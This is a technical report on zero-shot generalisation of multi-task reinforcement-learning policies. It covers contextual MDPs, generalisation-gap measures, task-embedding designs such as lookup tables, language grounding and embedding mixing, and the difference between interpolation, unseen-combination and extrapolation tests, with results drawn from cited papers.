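# Zero-shot generalisation of multi-task reinforcement-learning policies: interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

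## Tasks, policies and what zero-shot testing means

Zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained policy to carry out a task that was not in its training, without further learning on that task. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks and tells it each time which task it faces. Designers hope that an agent that has mastered a hundred related tasks might manage a new one at the first attempt, so that they need not train it again.

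For a long time, reinforcement-learning researchers hardly tested zero-shot generalisation. Their standard benchmarks scored a policy on the same environment it had trained in. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast this with supervised learning, where researchers keep test data separate from training data. They note that such policies do badly on even slightly altered versions of their environment, and often fail on a new random seed.

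### One task

An experimenter might set the body mass and target walking speed of a simulated two-legged walker. The walker's *state* at each moment is a list of numbers giving its joint angles, their rates of change and the motion of its torso. An *action* is a set of torques at the joints. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Here that rule is the physics simulator, and body mass is one of its constants. After each step the simulator also gives a *reward*, for example 1 if the walker moves at exactly the target speed and less the further its speed is from the target.

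These ingredients, together with a distribution over starting states, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks actions: a neural network that takes in the state and puts out torques, or a probability distribution over torques. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

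G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is an expectation because the starting state, the dynamics and the policy's own choices may all involve chance.

### A family of tasks

Making the walker's body heavier changes the dynamics, because the same torque moves it less. Raising the target speed changes only the reward. Either change gives the walker a different MDP. The *contextual Markov decision process*, which Assaf Hallak and co-workers proposed in 2015, combines all these MDPs into one object. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the full state consists of an underlying state and a context c. The environment draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. A walker that picked up a load partway through an episode would fall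 outside the definition, unless the load were part of the underlying state.

The context may affect the dynamics, the reward, the distribution of starting states and the observations (what the agent's sensors deliver). Only the set of actions has to be the same for all tasks. For the walker, c is a pair of numbers, mass and target speed. A choice of values for both is a *task configuration*, and each dimension along which configurations vary is a *factor*. In other task families, the context is harder to interpret. In Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels, the context is the generator's random seed, which completely determines the level but doesn't describe it. Contexts in robotics tend to be easier to interpret. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses a context that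 covers physical properties such as mass, friction, damping, actuator strength and latency.

If the policy receives the context as an input and the rest of the state is visible, the whole family becomes a single ordinary MDP with a longer state, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) explains. If the policy does not receive the context, the problem is only partially observable, and the policy has to infer the context from experience. A policy with memory could infer the walker's mass within a few steps, since a heavy body responds sluggishly. The target speed is harder to infer because it affects only the reward, which an ordinary policy does not take as input.

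Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, show with a small example what a policy loses when the context is hidden. In one context, action a₀ leads to a reward of 10. In a second, the transitions differ and a₀ leads to a reward of 1. In a third, a₀ leads to the same place as in the first, but the reward there has dropped to 1. A memoryless policy that receives only the state must do the same thing in all three. From this they derive a general result: a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as input. (It may exist anyway, if the state happens to give the context away or if the best actions never conflict.)

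That result concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. When Benjamins and colleagues varied the viscosity in a simulated walker's environment between 1 and 2.5 times its default, agents that received the context learned faster, reached higher final performance and failed less often on test contexts. But on a swinging pendulum of varying length, the context made no meaningful difference to average performance, and the agent without it did far better on some of the test lengths. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these experiments that direct access to the context does not always help and that how best to supply it remains an open question. Many multi-task systems turn a *task descriptor* (whatever information about the task the agent gets) into a learned vector, the *task embedding*, instead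 of feeding in the raw numbers.

### What multi-task training maximises

With a family of tasks in hand, the training objective needs only one more average. If G(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, the multi-task objective is

J(π) = E[G(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c).

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its descriptor is a one-hot code, a string of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the task.

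An average return can hide failures on particular tasks. A walker that moves well when light but falls over when heavy may still score well, particularly if p(c) produces few heavy bodies. Benjamins and colleagues found a similar problem in CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained one agent on 64 pole lengths, without telling it the length, and compared it with 64 agents each trained on a single length. The general agent's average return was at least 30 points lower, which they did not consider a huge loss, but it completed around 40% fewer episodes. Tasks with larger reward scales also count for more in the average. Meta-World avoids this problem in its reported results, though not in training, by measuring the share of attempts that succeed.

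### Zero-shot policy transfer

Kirk and colleagues define the *zero-shot policy transfer* problem by a contextual MDP and two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. The learner may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes, and its objective is to maximise expected return on the test contexts. In Procgen, for example, the learner trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then scored on the full distribution of levels. The two sets may overlap, as they do in Procgen, where the full distribution includes the 200 training levels. A *held-out task*, by contrast, is a configuration that the experimenter has kept out of training.

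In a zero-shot test, the policy's weights stay frozen, but its input may change. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that take the context as input and, at a new task, receive the new context value but keep their old parameters. For example, a walker that trained at 5 and 8 kilograms may receive the number 6.5, and the test is still zero-shot because the number describes the task without giving the policy any experience of it.

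Policies with memory are a borderline case. The definition lets a policy depend on the whole episode so far, so a recurrent network could estimate a robot's mass during the first few steps and adjust its gait. Under the survey's definition, this is zero-shot because the adaptation happens within the single evaluation episode. Strictly, though, the policy is using data from the new task. In this report, "zero-shot" without qualification means no training on the held-out task and no data from it. The phrase "zero-shot RL" is also used for a rather different problem, in which the agent first learns a compact model of its environment from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

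The definition does not specify how far the test tasks lie from the training tasks. If tasks differ in mass, for example, a test is zero-shot whether the held-out mass lies between two training masses (interpolation) or outside their range (extrapolation).

### The generalisation gap and its defects

The most common summary of such a test, besides the test score itself, is the *generalisation gap*:

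GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

where R is the expected return averaged over the contexts in the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walker A earns 900 on its training tasks and 700 on held-out ones, while walker B earns 500 and 480. A has a gap of 200 and B a gap of 20. Kirk and colleagues see a case for preferring B in a new setting, since its performance there is less likely to stray from what its designers measured. But A is the better walker on every task in the example. And a policy that twitches its joints at random, earning perhaps 30 on both sets, has a gap of about zero, which is their main warning about the measure.

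Using the gap also assumes that returns on the two sets are comparable. If the held-out bodies are heavier, even a perfect controller may earn less on them, which produces a positive gap without any failure to generalise. If they are easier to control, the gap shrinks for reasons unrelated to the policy. Cho and colleagues use a one-step example to argue that a small gap does not guarantee good performance on the new task. In the first context, policy A earns 10 and policy B earns 0; in the second, A earns 5 and B earns 8. A has a gap of 5 between the first context and the second, but it earns only 3 less than B in the second. B's gap of −8 suggests excellent transfer but mostly reflects its poor return in the first context.

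One remedy is to compare the policy's return on each test task with the best achievable return, a difference Benjamins and colleagues call the optimality gap. The best return is usually unknown, so they estimate it by training a specialist on each task. This requires much more training, and the specialist may also fall short of the best return. The survey recommends reporting test performance first and using the generalisation gap as a secondary figure, either to separate algorithms with very similar test scores or where assurance about deployment matters more than the highest average. That seems right, and it means that a gap is of little use to the reader without the two returns used to calculate it.

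### Few-shot adaptation and meta-learning

*Few-shot adaptation* gives the agent a small amount of experience of the new task, or a little training on it, before or during the test. This can be as simple as continuing to train an existing policy for a while. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains the agent to adapt. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two nested loops. The inner loop turns data from one task into a policy for that task, and the outer loop improves the inner loop across many tasks. In MAML, the outer loop learns starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps produce a large improvement on a new task. In RL², the inner loop is a recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so the agent adapts by remembering its earlier experience of the task.

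In this literature, the number of shots, K, is the number of free episodes at the start of a trial, whose return does not count towards the score. When K = 0, scoring begins with the first episode, but the trial may still run over several episodes and the agent may improve from one to the next. Only the first episode could count as a zero-shot test, and only in the looser sense that allows memory.

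An ordinary multi-task policy does not take in data from the new task, so any generalisation it shows is always zero-shot, as Beck and colleagues observe. Whether it generalises then depends on the task descriptor. With a one-hot code, a new task switches on an input that was never active in training, so generalisation may be impossible, whereas a meta-learner could still identify the task from experience.

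Meta-World is an example of how easily a benchmark can fail to measure zero-shot generalisation. Its multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, score the agent on the same tasks it trained on. Its meta-learning tests, ML10 and ML45, hold out five tasks, but McLean and colleagues score the agent only after ten episodes of adaptation on each.

### Why a training score cannot show generalisation

The MT10 and MT50 scores measure how well one network can learn many skills. They cannot show how it would perform on another task, because very different policies can get the same training score. For example, a walking policy that has learned how gait should change with mass is indistinguishable, on the masses used in training, from one that has stored a separate gait for each of them.

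Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, produced such policies on purpose. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms, and each task specified the layout of the doorways, the goal's position and the agent's starting position and direction. They trained it on 40 tasks and varied only how long it explored at random. Exploration faded out after 50,000 steps in the shortest schedule and after all 500,000 in the longest. Over 100 random seeds, the schedules led to nearly the same training performance. On 40 unseen tasks, the agents that had explored longer did better, including on doorway layouts they had never encountered. Longer exploration had taught them what to do in places that the best routes through the training tasks never visit, so their scores on those routes did not reflect what they had learned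 there.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats image labelling as a game in which the agent repeatedly guesses the label of one picture and loses a point for every wrong guess. When the trained policy mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two modified versions matched it on the training pictures and beat it on new ones. After a wrong first guess, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels in order of confidence.

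Choosing a policy by its training score can select the one that does worse on new tasks. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which it can learn to do perfectly for the zoos in its training set. Training favours the map, but peeking works better in new zoos if the robot misreads more than 5% of their maps.

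## How a task embedding steers a policy, and where the embedding for a new task comes from

A policy with frozen weights and no memory can behave differently on a new task than on old ones only if its input differs. In a multi-task policy, the input that identifies the task is usually a task embedding, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The policy's performance on a held-out task therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the embedding and on where the embedding for the new task comes from.

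In *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training*, Hua, Chen and Xu (2022) trained a simple network on several task families. One of them, HalfCheetah-Vel, has a simulated two-legged runner (the half-cheetah) and ten target speeds, from 1 to 10 metres per second in steps of 1. The task descriptor is a one-hot code with ten positions, which a single layer of weights turns into three numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot code picks out one column of the matrix, so this layer works as a lookup table with one learned vector per speed. The network rescales the vector to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. A separate two-layer network turns the current state into 16 numbers. A four-layer network, the decoder, takes all 19 numbers and outputs a probability distribution over torques. Changing the three task numbers therefore changes the torques the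 runner gets in the same state.

### Concatenation, modulation and generated weights

Joining the two vectors end to end, as Hua and co-workers did, is called *concatenation*. If s is the state (or its encoding) and e the embedding, the first layer after the join computes

W₁s + W₂e + b

before its nonlinearity. The middle term doesn't depend on the state. The embedding therefore acts as a task-specific offset: it moves the threshold at which each unit of that layer switches on, and the later layers have to turn those offsets into different behaviour.

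Many recent agents use concatenation in more than one place. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced EZ-M, a humanoid-control agent that learns a model of its environment and searches through imagined futures before it acts. Its task vector goes into the modules that encode the state, predict the next state, predict the reward and propose actions. In the paper's ablations, the agent did worse without the vector, particularly when the next-state and reward modules lacked it. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose state encoder, dynamics model and reward model likewise receive a learnable task embedding.

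*Modulation* gives the embedding a stronger grip. A small extra network computes a scale a(e) and a shift c(e) for every unit of a hidden layer, and the layer's output h becomes

h′ = a(e) ⊙ h + c(e)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The shift does what concatenation does. The scale can also make a unit respond more strongly or less, or silence it altogether, and a designer can apply it at every layer. For a heavier walker, it could amplify the units that drive the hips without changing which postures activate them.

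The third option is a *hypernetwork*, a second network that takes the embedding and outputs the policy's weights, so each embedding gets its own policy network. HyperZero, for example, generates a policy this way from a task's reward and dynamics parameters. The drawback is that the hypernetwork has to produce thousands of weights correctly, and an error at an unfamiliar embedding can affect every layer of the policy.

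The boundaries between these designs are less sharp than the names suggest. In one of their experiments, Petangoda, Pascual-Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied every entry of the state by every entry of the embedding and fed in the products along with the original vectors. A layer that takes those products computes

(e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + …)s

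so the weights it applies to the state are themselves a mixture, with the embedding's entries as the proportions. That is a hypernetwork of the simplest kind, confined to one layer. None of these designs guarantees a sensible action at an embedding the network did not meet in training.

### Which losses train the embedding

The vectors in a lookup table start as arbitrary numbers and are trained by gradient descent, like any other weights. Hua and colleagues trained theirs with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network, the critic, estimates the return that an action will lead to. The policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The gradient runs from the critic's estimate back through the torques and the decoder into the embedding. The vector for 3 m/s changes only with experience of the 3 m/s task.

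This loss scores torques at only ten points on the sphere, and it doesn't require the vector for 3 m/s to lie between those for 2 and 4 m/s. The vectors still ended up in an orderly arrangement. When Hua and co-workers coloured the sphere by how fast the half-cheetah ran at each point, the speeds formed a continuous pattern.

To help with this, they added random noise to each vector during training, so that the decoder had to act well in a small neighbourhood of every trained vector. They tested the effect in Ant-Dir, a family of tasks in which a four-legged robot must run in one of 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. Without the noise, some test runs ended early on 16 of the 72 trained tasks (24 directions, three random seeds). With the noise, no test runs ended early. The two versions had looked much the same during training.

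In Hua and colleagues' comparison, a policy with learned embeddings did much better than one that received the bare one-hot code next to the raw state. The policy with embeddings scored −137 on HalfCheetah-Vel, where 0 would be perfect, and 1,217 on Ant-Dir, while the one-hot policy scored −609 and 196. But the one-hot policy also lacked the separate state encoder, and its first layer already turned the code into a learned offset for each task. A third design, with a separate output layer for each task, reached −145 and 1,020. The comparison favours the whole architecture, and it is hard to say how much of that is due to the embedding.

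Other losses put other information into the vector. In EZ-M, the embedding also receives gradients from predicting rewards, future returns and the next internal state. A prediction loss can separate two tasks that call for the same action in most states but give different rewards for it, whereas a loss on actions alone does little to separate them.

### Sources of an embedding for an unseen task

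After training, the decoder accepts any vector of the right length. The designs differ in what they need in order to supply a suitable one.

| Source of the embedding | What it needs for a new task | Strictly zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one vector per task | Training or a search on the new task, or a vector taken or mixed from old tasks | Only if choosing the vector involves no trials |
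| Encoder of physical parameters | The parameter values | Yes |
| Encoder of component labels | Labels that all occurred in training | Yes |
| Language encoder | A sentence | Yes |
| Encoder of recent experience | States, actions and often rewards from the new task | No |

**Lookup tables.** EZ-M takes its table of task vectors from TD-MPC2, a 2023 agent. The table has one vector for each training task, so a new task has no entry. Liu and colleagues suggest learning a vector for the new task while reusing the rest of the network. That would probably take little compute, but it is still training on the new task. Their experiments test EZ-M only on tasks it was trained on.

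Hua and colleagues froze all the weights and searched the sphere for a vector that suited the new task. They sampled some vectors, ran an episode with each, kept those with the highest returns, then sampled more nearby and repeated. The search reached its final performance within three rounds. Because every candidate needed an episode of the new task, this is few-shot adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation. Reusing the vector of a similar old task avoids the search, provided that someone can tell which task is similar without running episodes of the new task.

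An encoder of physical parameters maps numbers to vectors, so one trained on bodies of 5 and 8 kilograms can immediately produce a vector for 6.5 kilograms, or for 20, though the decoder may not be able to use it. The designer also has to know the parameter values, which is easy in a simulator but may be hard on a real robot whose friction nobody has measured. And the encoder can only represent factors that varied in training. If gravity was constant, the encoder could not have learned useful weights for a gravity input.

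With component labels, each part of the task has its own learned vector, and the encoder combines these vectors. SynPo, for example, combines an embedding of the environment with an embedding of the task. Such an encoder can represent new combinations of known parts, but it has no vector for a part it hasn't seen in training. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weights can also serve as the task descriptor. Methods based on successor features start from this form of reward.

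**Language.** A sentence is the easiest descriptor for a person to supply, but a text encoder's vectors reflect what sentences mean, while the policy needs a vector that leads to the right actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CoTA-DT, which learns entirely from recorded trajectories. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from past states, past actions and the return still to be achieved. It is built on a frozen language model of about a billion parameters, with a small trainable add-on.

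During training, a small recurrent network computes the task embedding z, a vector of 64 numbers, from the latest 20 steps of a trajectory. Four losses shape z. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of neighbouring segments of the same trajectory and pushes apart those of different tasks. An alignment loss brings a task's average vector close to the encoding of the sentence describing it. The other two losses train the system to use z, along with other inputs, to predict the next state and reward and the total future reward.

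A new task has no trajectory to feed into the recurrent network, so CoTA-DT works backwards from the sentence. It encodes the sentence as a vector w in the space where training aligned the two kinds of vector. Then it starts from z = 0 and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

1 − cos(P(z), w)

where P is the learned map from z into the shared space and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After 200 such steps, z is ready. Everything else stays frozen, and the agent has not yet acted in the new task.

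This *language-grounded initialisation* is strictly zero-shot, but most of the published results are not, because after 20 steps in the new task CoTA-DT replaces z with a vector computed from its recent experience. Episodes last 200 steps in three of the four benchmarks, so the embedding comes from experience of the new task for nine tenths of each episode. In the fourth, Point-Robot, a point has to travel to a target on a plane, and episodes end after 20 steps, so the embedding comes from the sentence alone. CoTA-DT scored −7.9 on five held-out targets in this benchmark, against −8.7 for the best earlier method. BC-Z, an older design that passes the output of a frozen sentence encoder straight to the policy, scored −13.0.

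Removing the alignment loss lowered the Point-Robot score to −12.3, a larger effect than removing any of the other three losses, which makes sense because the search for z relies on the alignment. Pretraining on text also mattered. The same architecture with random frozen weights in place of the language model scored −11.2, whereas a small transformer with a separate pretrained text encoder scored −8.4.

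The sentences in this benchmark don't test language understanding much, though. A typical one reads "Navigate to position (-0.75, 0.93), distance 1.19, heading northwest", so the encoder is reading parameters put into words. (The robot-arm tasks have more natural descriptions, such as "rotate faucet clockwise".) Bare coordinates scored −8.8. Inserting "the weather is nice today" lowered the score to −11.5, close to the result without any alignment. Zhao and colleagues describe the performance across wordings as remarkably stable, which is hard to reconcile with the −11.5 score.

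**Experience.** An encoder of recent experience can identify a task that nobody has described. Examples are CoTA-DT's recurrent network and the encoder in PEARL, a meta-learning method, which takes a set of past transitions in any order. If tasks differ only in their reward, as they do when only the target speed changes, such an encoder needs the rewards as input at test time. In CoTA-DT, continually updating the task vector z seems to add little once its starting value is good. When Zhao and co-workers initialised z from five recorded trajectories of a new Meta-World task, the return was 1,295 with z fixed and 1,318 with updating.

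### One vector for dynamics and one for the goal

A table with one entry per task treats "heavy cart, balance on the left" and "heavy cart, balance on the right" as unrelated. In Disentangled Skill Embeddings, Petangoda and colleagues instead represent each task with two vectors, z for the dynamics and g for the goal, and the policy takes both as input along with the state. Three kinds of dynamics and three goals make nine tasks but need only six vectors. If training has included each kind of dynamics and each goal at least once, all nine tasks have an embedding, including those the agent has never tried.

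Each entry is a small Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws a vector at every step. In its simpler form, training maximises

J = mean of G(i, j) − λ₁ · mean of KL(q(z|i), p) − λ₂ · mean of KL(q(g|j), p)

where G(i, j) is the expected return with dynamics i and goal j, q(z|i) and q(g|j) are the learned distributions, and p is a fixed reference distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The gradient for the entry of dynamics i averages over all the goals that occurred with those dynamics. That entry therefore has to suit all of them, which discourages it from storing anything about a particular goal. The same holds for the goal entries.

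The experiments used two such grids. In one, a cart of mass 0.2, 1 or 2 had to balance a pole at the left, middle or right of its track. In the other, a two-part robot arm, its length divided in one of three ways, had to reach one of three points. The state did not include the point's position. Petangoda and co-workers trained either on six tasks, holding out the three on the diagonal, or on four tasks, holding out the other five. Every held-out task combined dynamics and a goal that had each appeared in training.

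For the cart, they retrained both the embeddings and the shared weights on each held-out task. The split embeddings gave a better start than a single embedding per task, and sometimes solved the new task at once, but these learning curves are mainly evidence about retraining. For the arm, they also list the rewards before retraining, which amount to a zero-shot test. The averages below come from those rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

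| Tasks in training | Held-out tasks | Separate vectors, mean reward | Single vector, mean reward | Separate vectors better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | −17.2 | −24.1 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 5 | −27.7 | −22.5 | 0 of 5 |

Petangoda and colleagues report that the separate vectors did better on average than the single one, −21.96 against −24.29. The results they list for eight tasks don't support this, since they average −23.8 for the separate vectors and −23.1 for the single one.

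The reversal between the two splits may come from how arms and goals were paired in training. With six training tasks, every arm occurred with two goals and every goal with two arms. With four, two of the arms occurred with only one goal, and two of the goals with only one arm. An arm's entry trained with a single goal can store facts about that goal, which can hurt performance when the goal changes. The same applies to a goal's entry trained with a single arm. Four of the five held-out tasks combined two such entries. On the fifth, where both entries had been trained with two partners, the separate vectors trailed by only 1.5 points. This explanation is a guess from a few noisy numbers (the stated error on the fifth task was 12 points), but it fits the way the loss works. Using two vectors separates dynamics from goals only if the training tasks vary one while the other stays the same.

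### Mixing two embeddings

A lookup table can also supply a new vector without any encoder, by blending two of its entries. Hua and colleagues tested this in 2022, with small networks and simulated bodies. They took the embeddings e₁ and e₂ of two trained tasks and computed

e′ = N(βe₁ + (1 − β)e₂)

where β sets the proportions and N rescales the result to length 1. At β = 1 the policy gets the first task's embedding, at β = 0 the second's, and in between a point on the arc that joins them.

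This worked very well between 2 and 3 m/s in HalfCheetah-Vel. In one training run, β values of 0.67, 0.42 and 0.25 produced speeds of 2.20, 2.50 and 2.70 m/s, and two other runs gave similar results. But Hua and co-workers searched for the β that fit each target speed. The weights stayed frozen, but the search used trials of the new task, so these results are zero-shot only in a loose sense. They had also planned to interpolate between 1 and 2 m/s, but changed the pair for this test because in some runs the half-cheetah had learned to move at 1 m/s on its hands. There may be no useful gait halfway between moving that way and running.

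Fixing β at 0.5 is the stricter test because it needs no search. For targets of 5.5 m/s and above, the half-cheetah ran within 0.1 m/s of the midpoint in every case but one, where it ran at 9.02 m/s instead of 9.5. It did worse at low speeds, running at 0.96, 1.23 and 1.25 m/s in the three runs with a target of 1.5. Hua and colleagues counted 25 of 27 cases in which the resulting speed was between the two trained speeds.

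When β is above 1 or below 0, the mixture lies beyond one of the two entries. The next table compares the measured speeds, from a single training run, with the speeds that strictly proportional mixing would give.

| β | Mixing 1 and 2 m/s: proportional / measured | Mixing 4 and 5 m/s: proportional / measured | Mixing 9 and 10 m/s: proportional / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 / 1.04 | 3.2 / 3.03 | 8.2 / 8.12 |
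| 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.01 | 3.5 / 3.50 | 8.5 / 8.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.99 | 3.8 / 3.84 | 8.8 / 8.76 |
| −0.2 | 2.2 / 2.07 | 5.2 / 5.21 | 10.2 / 10.10 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 / 2.19 | 5.5 / 5.53 | 10.5 / 10.29 |
| −0.8 | 2.8 / 2.35 | 5.8 / 5.87 | 10.8 / 10.19 |

The speeds in the middle column, between 3 and 6 m/s, lie well inside the training range, and the decoder had learned from other tasks in that region, so these results don't show extrapolation. Outside the range, the method almost stops working. The half-cheetah did not go much slower than 1 m/s or faster than about 10.3 m/s, and pushing β further, from −0.5 to −0.8, slowed it down.

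Ant-Dir has no such edge, because its 24 training directions cover the whole circle, but mixing failed more often there. Going beyond the pair 120° and 135° worked well, with β = 1.8 giving 107.03°, where proportional mixing would give 108°. Going beyond 0° and 15° failed. The robot went to 355.72° instead of 22.5° at β = −0.5, and to 49.29° instead of 27° at β = −0.8. These targets were surrounded by training directions, which included 30° and 345°.

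Interpolating between two trained directions also failed sometimes. With β fixed at 0.5, Hua and colleagues count 66 successes in 72 cases, and some of the failures were severe. In one run, the robot moved at 175.41° when given the midpoint between 90° and 105°. In another, it moved at 308.21° when given the midpoint between 165° and 180°, about 136 degrees off course.

So a policy can fail at some points even in a smooth embedding space. Because the decoder is continuous, a small change in the embedding makes only a small change to the torques at any one step. But over an episode's 200 steps, these differences can accumulate until the body stumbles or settles into another gait. Training corrected such failures only near the trained vectors. Bad points can also lie close to good ones. For the 97.5° target, where the policy had ended at 175.41°, Hua and co-workers searched over β and found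 a mixture that came within about two degrees of the target in all three runs.

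## Three kinds of held-out test: interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

The difficulty of a held-out task depends partly on which tasks the policy trained on. An experimenter who can set each factor separately can adjust this difficulty by choosing which combinations of values to include in training. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which tasks differ in friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training tasks form two lines that meet at (1, 1).

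An *interpolation test* uses tasks that lie between training tasks. An *unseen-combination test* uses tasks whose factor values all occurred in training, but never in that combination. In an *extrapolation test*, at least one factor takes a value outside its training range.

| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | Interpolation | On one of the two lines, between training values |
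| 0.8 | 0.8 | Unseen combination | Training included both values, but only with a 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Unseen combination | The same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Unseen combination | The same |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | Friction is below its range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation | Both factors are above their ranges |

The first row is a held-out task only if training left a gap there, for example by using friction values of 0.7 and 0.8 but none in between.

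If friction and gravity varied independently over the whole square from 0.5 to 1, an experimenter could test only interpolation and extrapolation. An L with thick arms is an intermediate case, in which the two vary together a little. With thin arms, the policy never trains on a task in which both differ from 1, and Kirk and co-workers expect this to make every kind of generalisation harder.

Benjamins and colleagues tried all three shapes on CartPole, varying the length of the pole and the interval between control updates. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps, with ten random seeds. Agents trained on the full rectangle did fairly well inside it and in large areas around it. But no agent handled unseen combinations reliably, whether or not it received context values as input. The agent with context input coped better with long update intervals, and its advantage was clearest with the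 thinnest L, which surprised Benjamins and co-workers. (They describe its extra inputs as pole length and gravity, so it may never have received the update interval.)

### Inside and outside the convex hull

The usual way to make "between the training tasks" precise is the *convex hull*. This is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For the L, it is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), where neither factor exceeds 1 and

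friction + gravity ≥ 1.5

The point (0.8, 0.8) has a sum of 1.6, so it lies inside. It is the average

0.4 × (0.5, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 1)

The point (0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 1 and lies outside, though it too uses only values from the training ranges.

A body's grip on level ground is proportional to friction times gravity. In every training task, at least one of these factors is 1, so their product equals friction + gravity − 1. A policy could therefore use this sum instead of the product and perform just as well in training. When both factors are 0.8, the sum gives 0.6 instead of the correct 0.64. When both are 0.5, it gives 0 instead of 0.25, so the policy would move as if the ground had no grip.

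Kirk and colleagues use *combinatorial interpolation* for test points inside the hull but outside the training set. Yet their examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), are outside the triangular hull. These points fit the simpler definition of an unseen combination, which requires only that training included each value separately.

The gap between the two definitions widens quickly as the number of factors grows. If training varies one factor at a time from a common starting point, the hull fills 1/N! of the box formed by the N training ranges. That is half of the box with two factors, a sixth with three and 1/120 with five, so most unseen combinations of five factors are outside the hull.

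A point inside the hull can be farther from the nearest training task than a point outside it. For example, (0.8, 0.8) is inside the hull and 0.2 away from the nearest training task, while (0.5, 0.9) is outside the hull and 0.1 away.

### Factors without an order

A test can interpolate between values of a numeric parameter such as gravity, where 0.8 lies between 0.5 and 1, but not between categories such as the colour of a cube. Categories can instead be tested in unseen combinations. In a benchmark from *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a robot arm has to pick up a cube in one of four colours and put it on a plate in one of four colours. The training demonstrations cover the four combinations in which the colours match, and the test covers the other 12.

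A descriptor for such a task can have one entry per component, set to 1 if the component is present and 0 if not. "Red cube, blue plate" then becomes eight numbers, two of them 1. Each descriptor is a corner of an eight-dimensional cube. CompoSuite, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, also builds its tasks from components.

A corner can never be a weighted average of other corners. A weighted average of corners has a 0 in an entry only if every corner with positive weight has a 0 there, and a 1 only if every such corner has a 1 there. So if the average equals the held-out corner, every corner with positive weight must match it in every entry, which makes them the same corner.

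By the hull criterion, all 12 held-out combinations are therefore extrapolation. A single held-out combination would also be extrapolation, even if the robot had trained on the other 15. For categorical factors, the hull criterion does not measure difficulty, and the pattern of combinations in training is more informative.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several such patterns in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the design problem is the same. N factors of k values each give kᴺ combinations, but showing every value at least once takes only about kN changes to the scene. A *diagonal* pattern changes all the factors at once and never reuses a value. An *L* pattern changes one factor at a time from a fixed base. A *stair* pattern also changes one factor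 at a time, but keeps each change. In simulation, with two factors of ten values each, all three patterns came close to the results of full coverage with 20 changes instead of 100.

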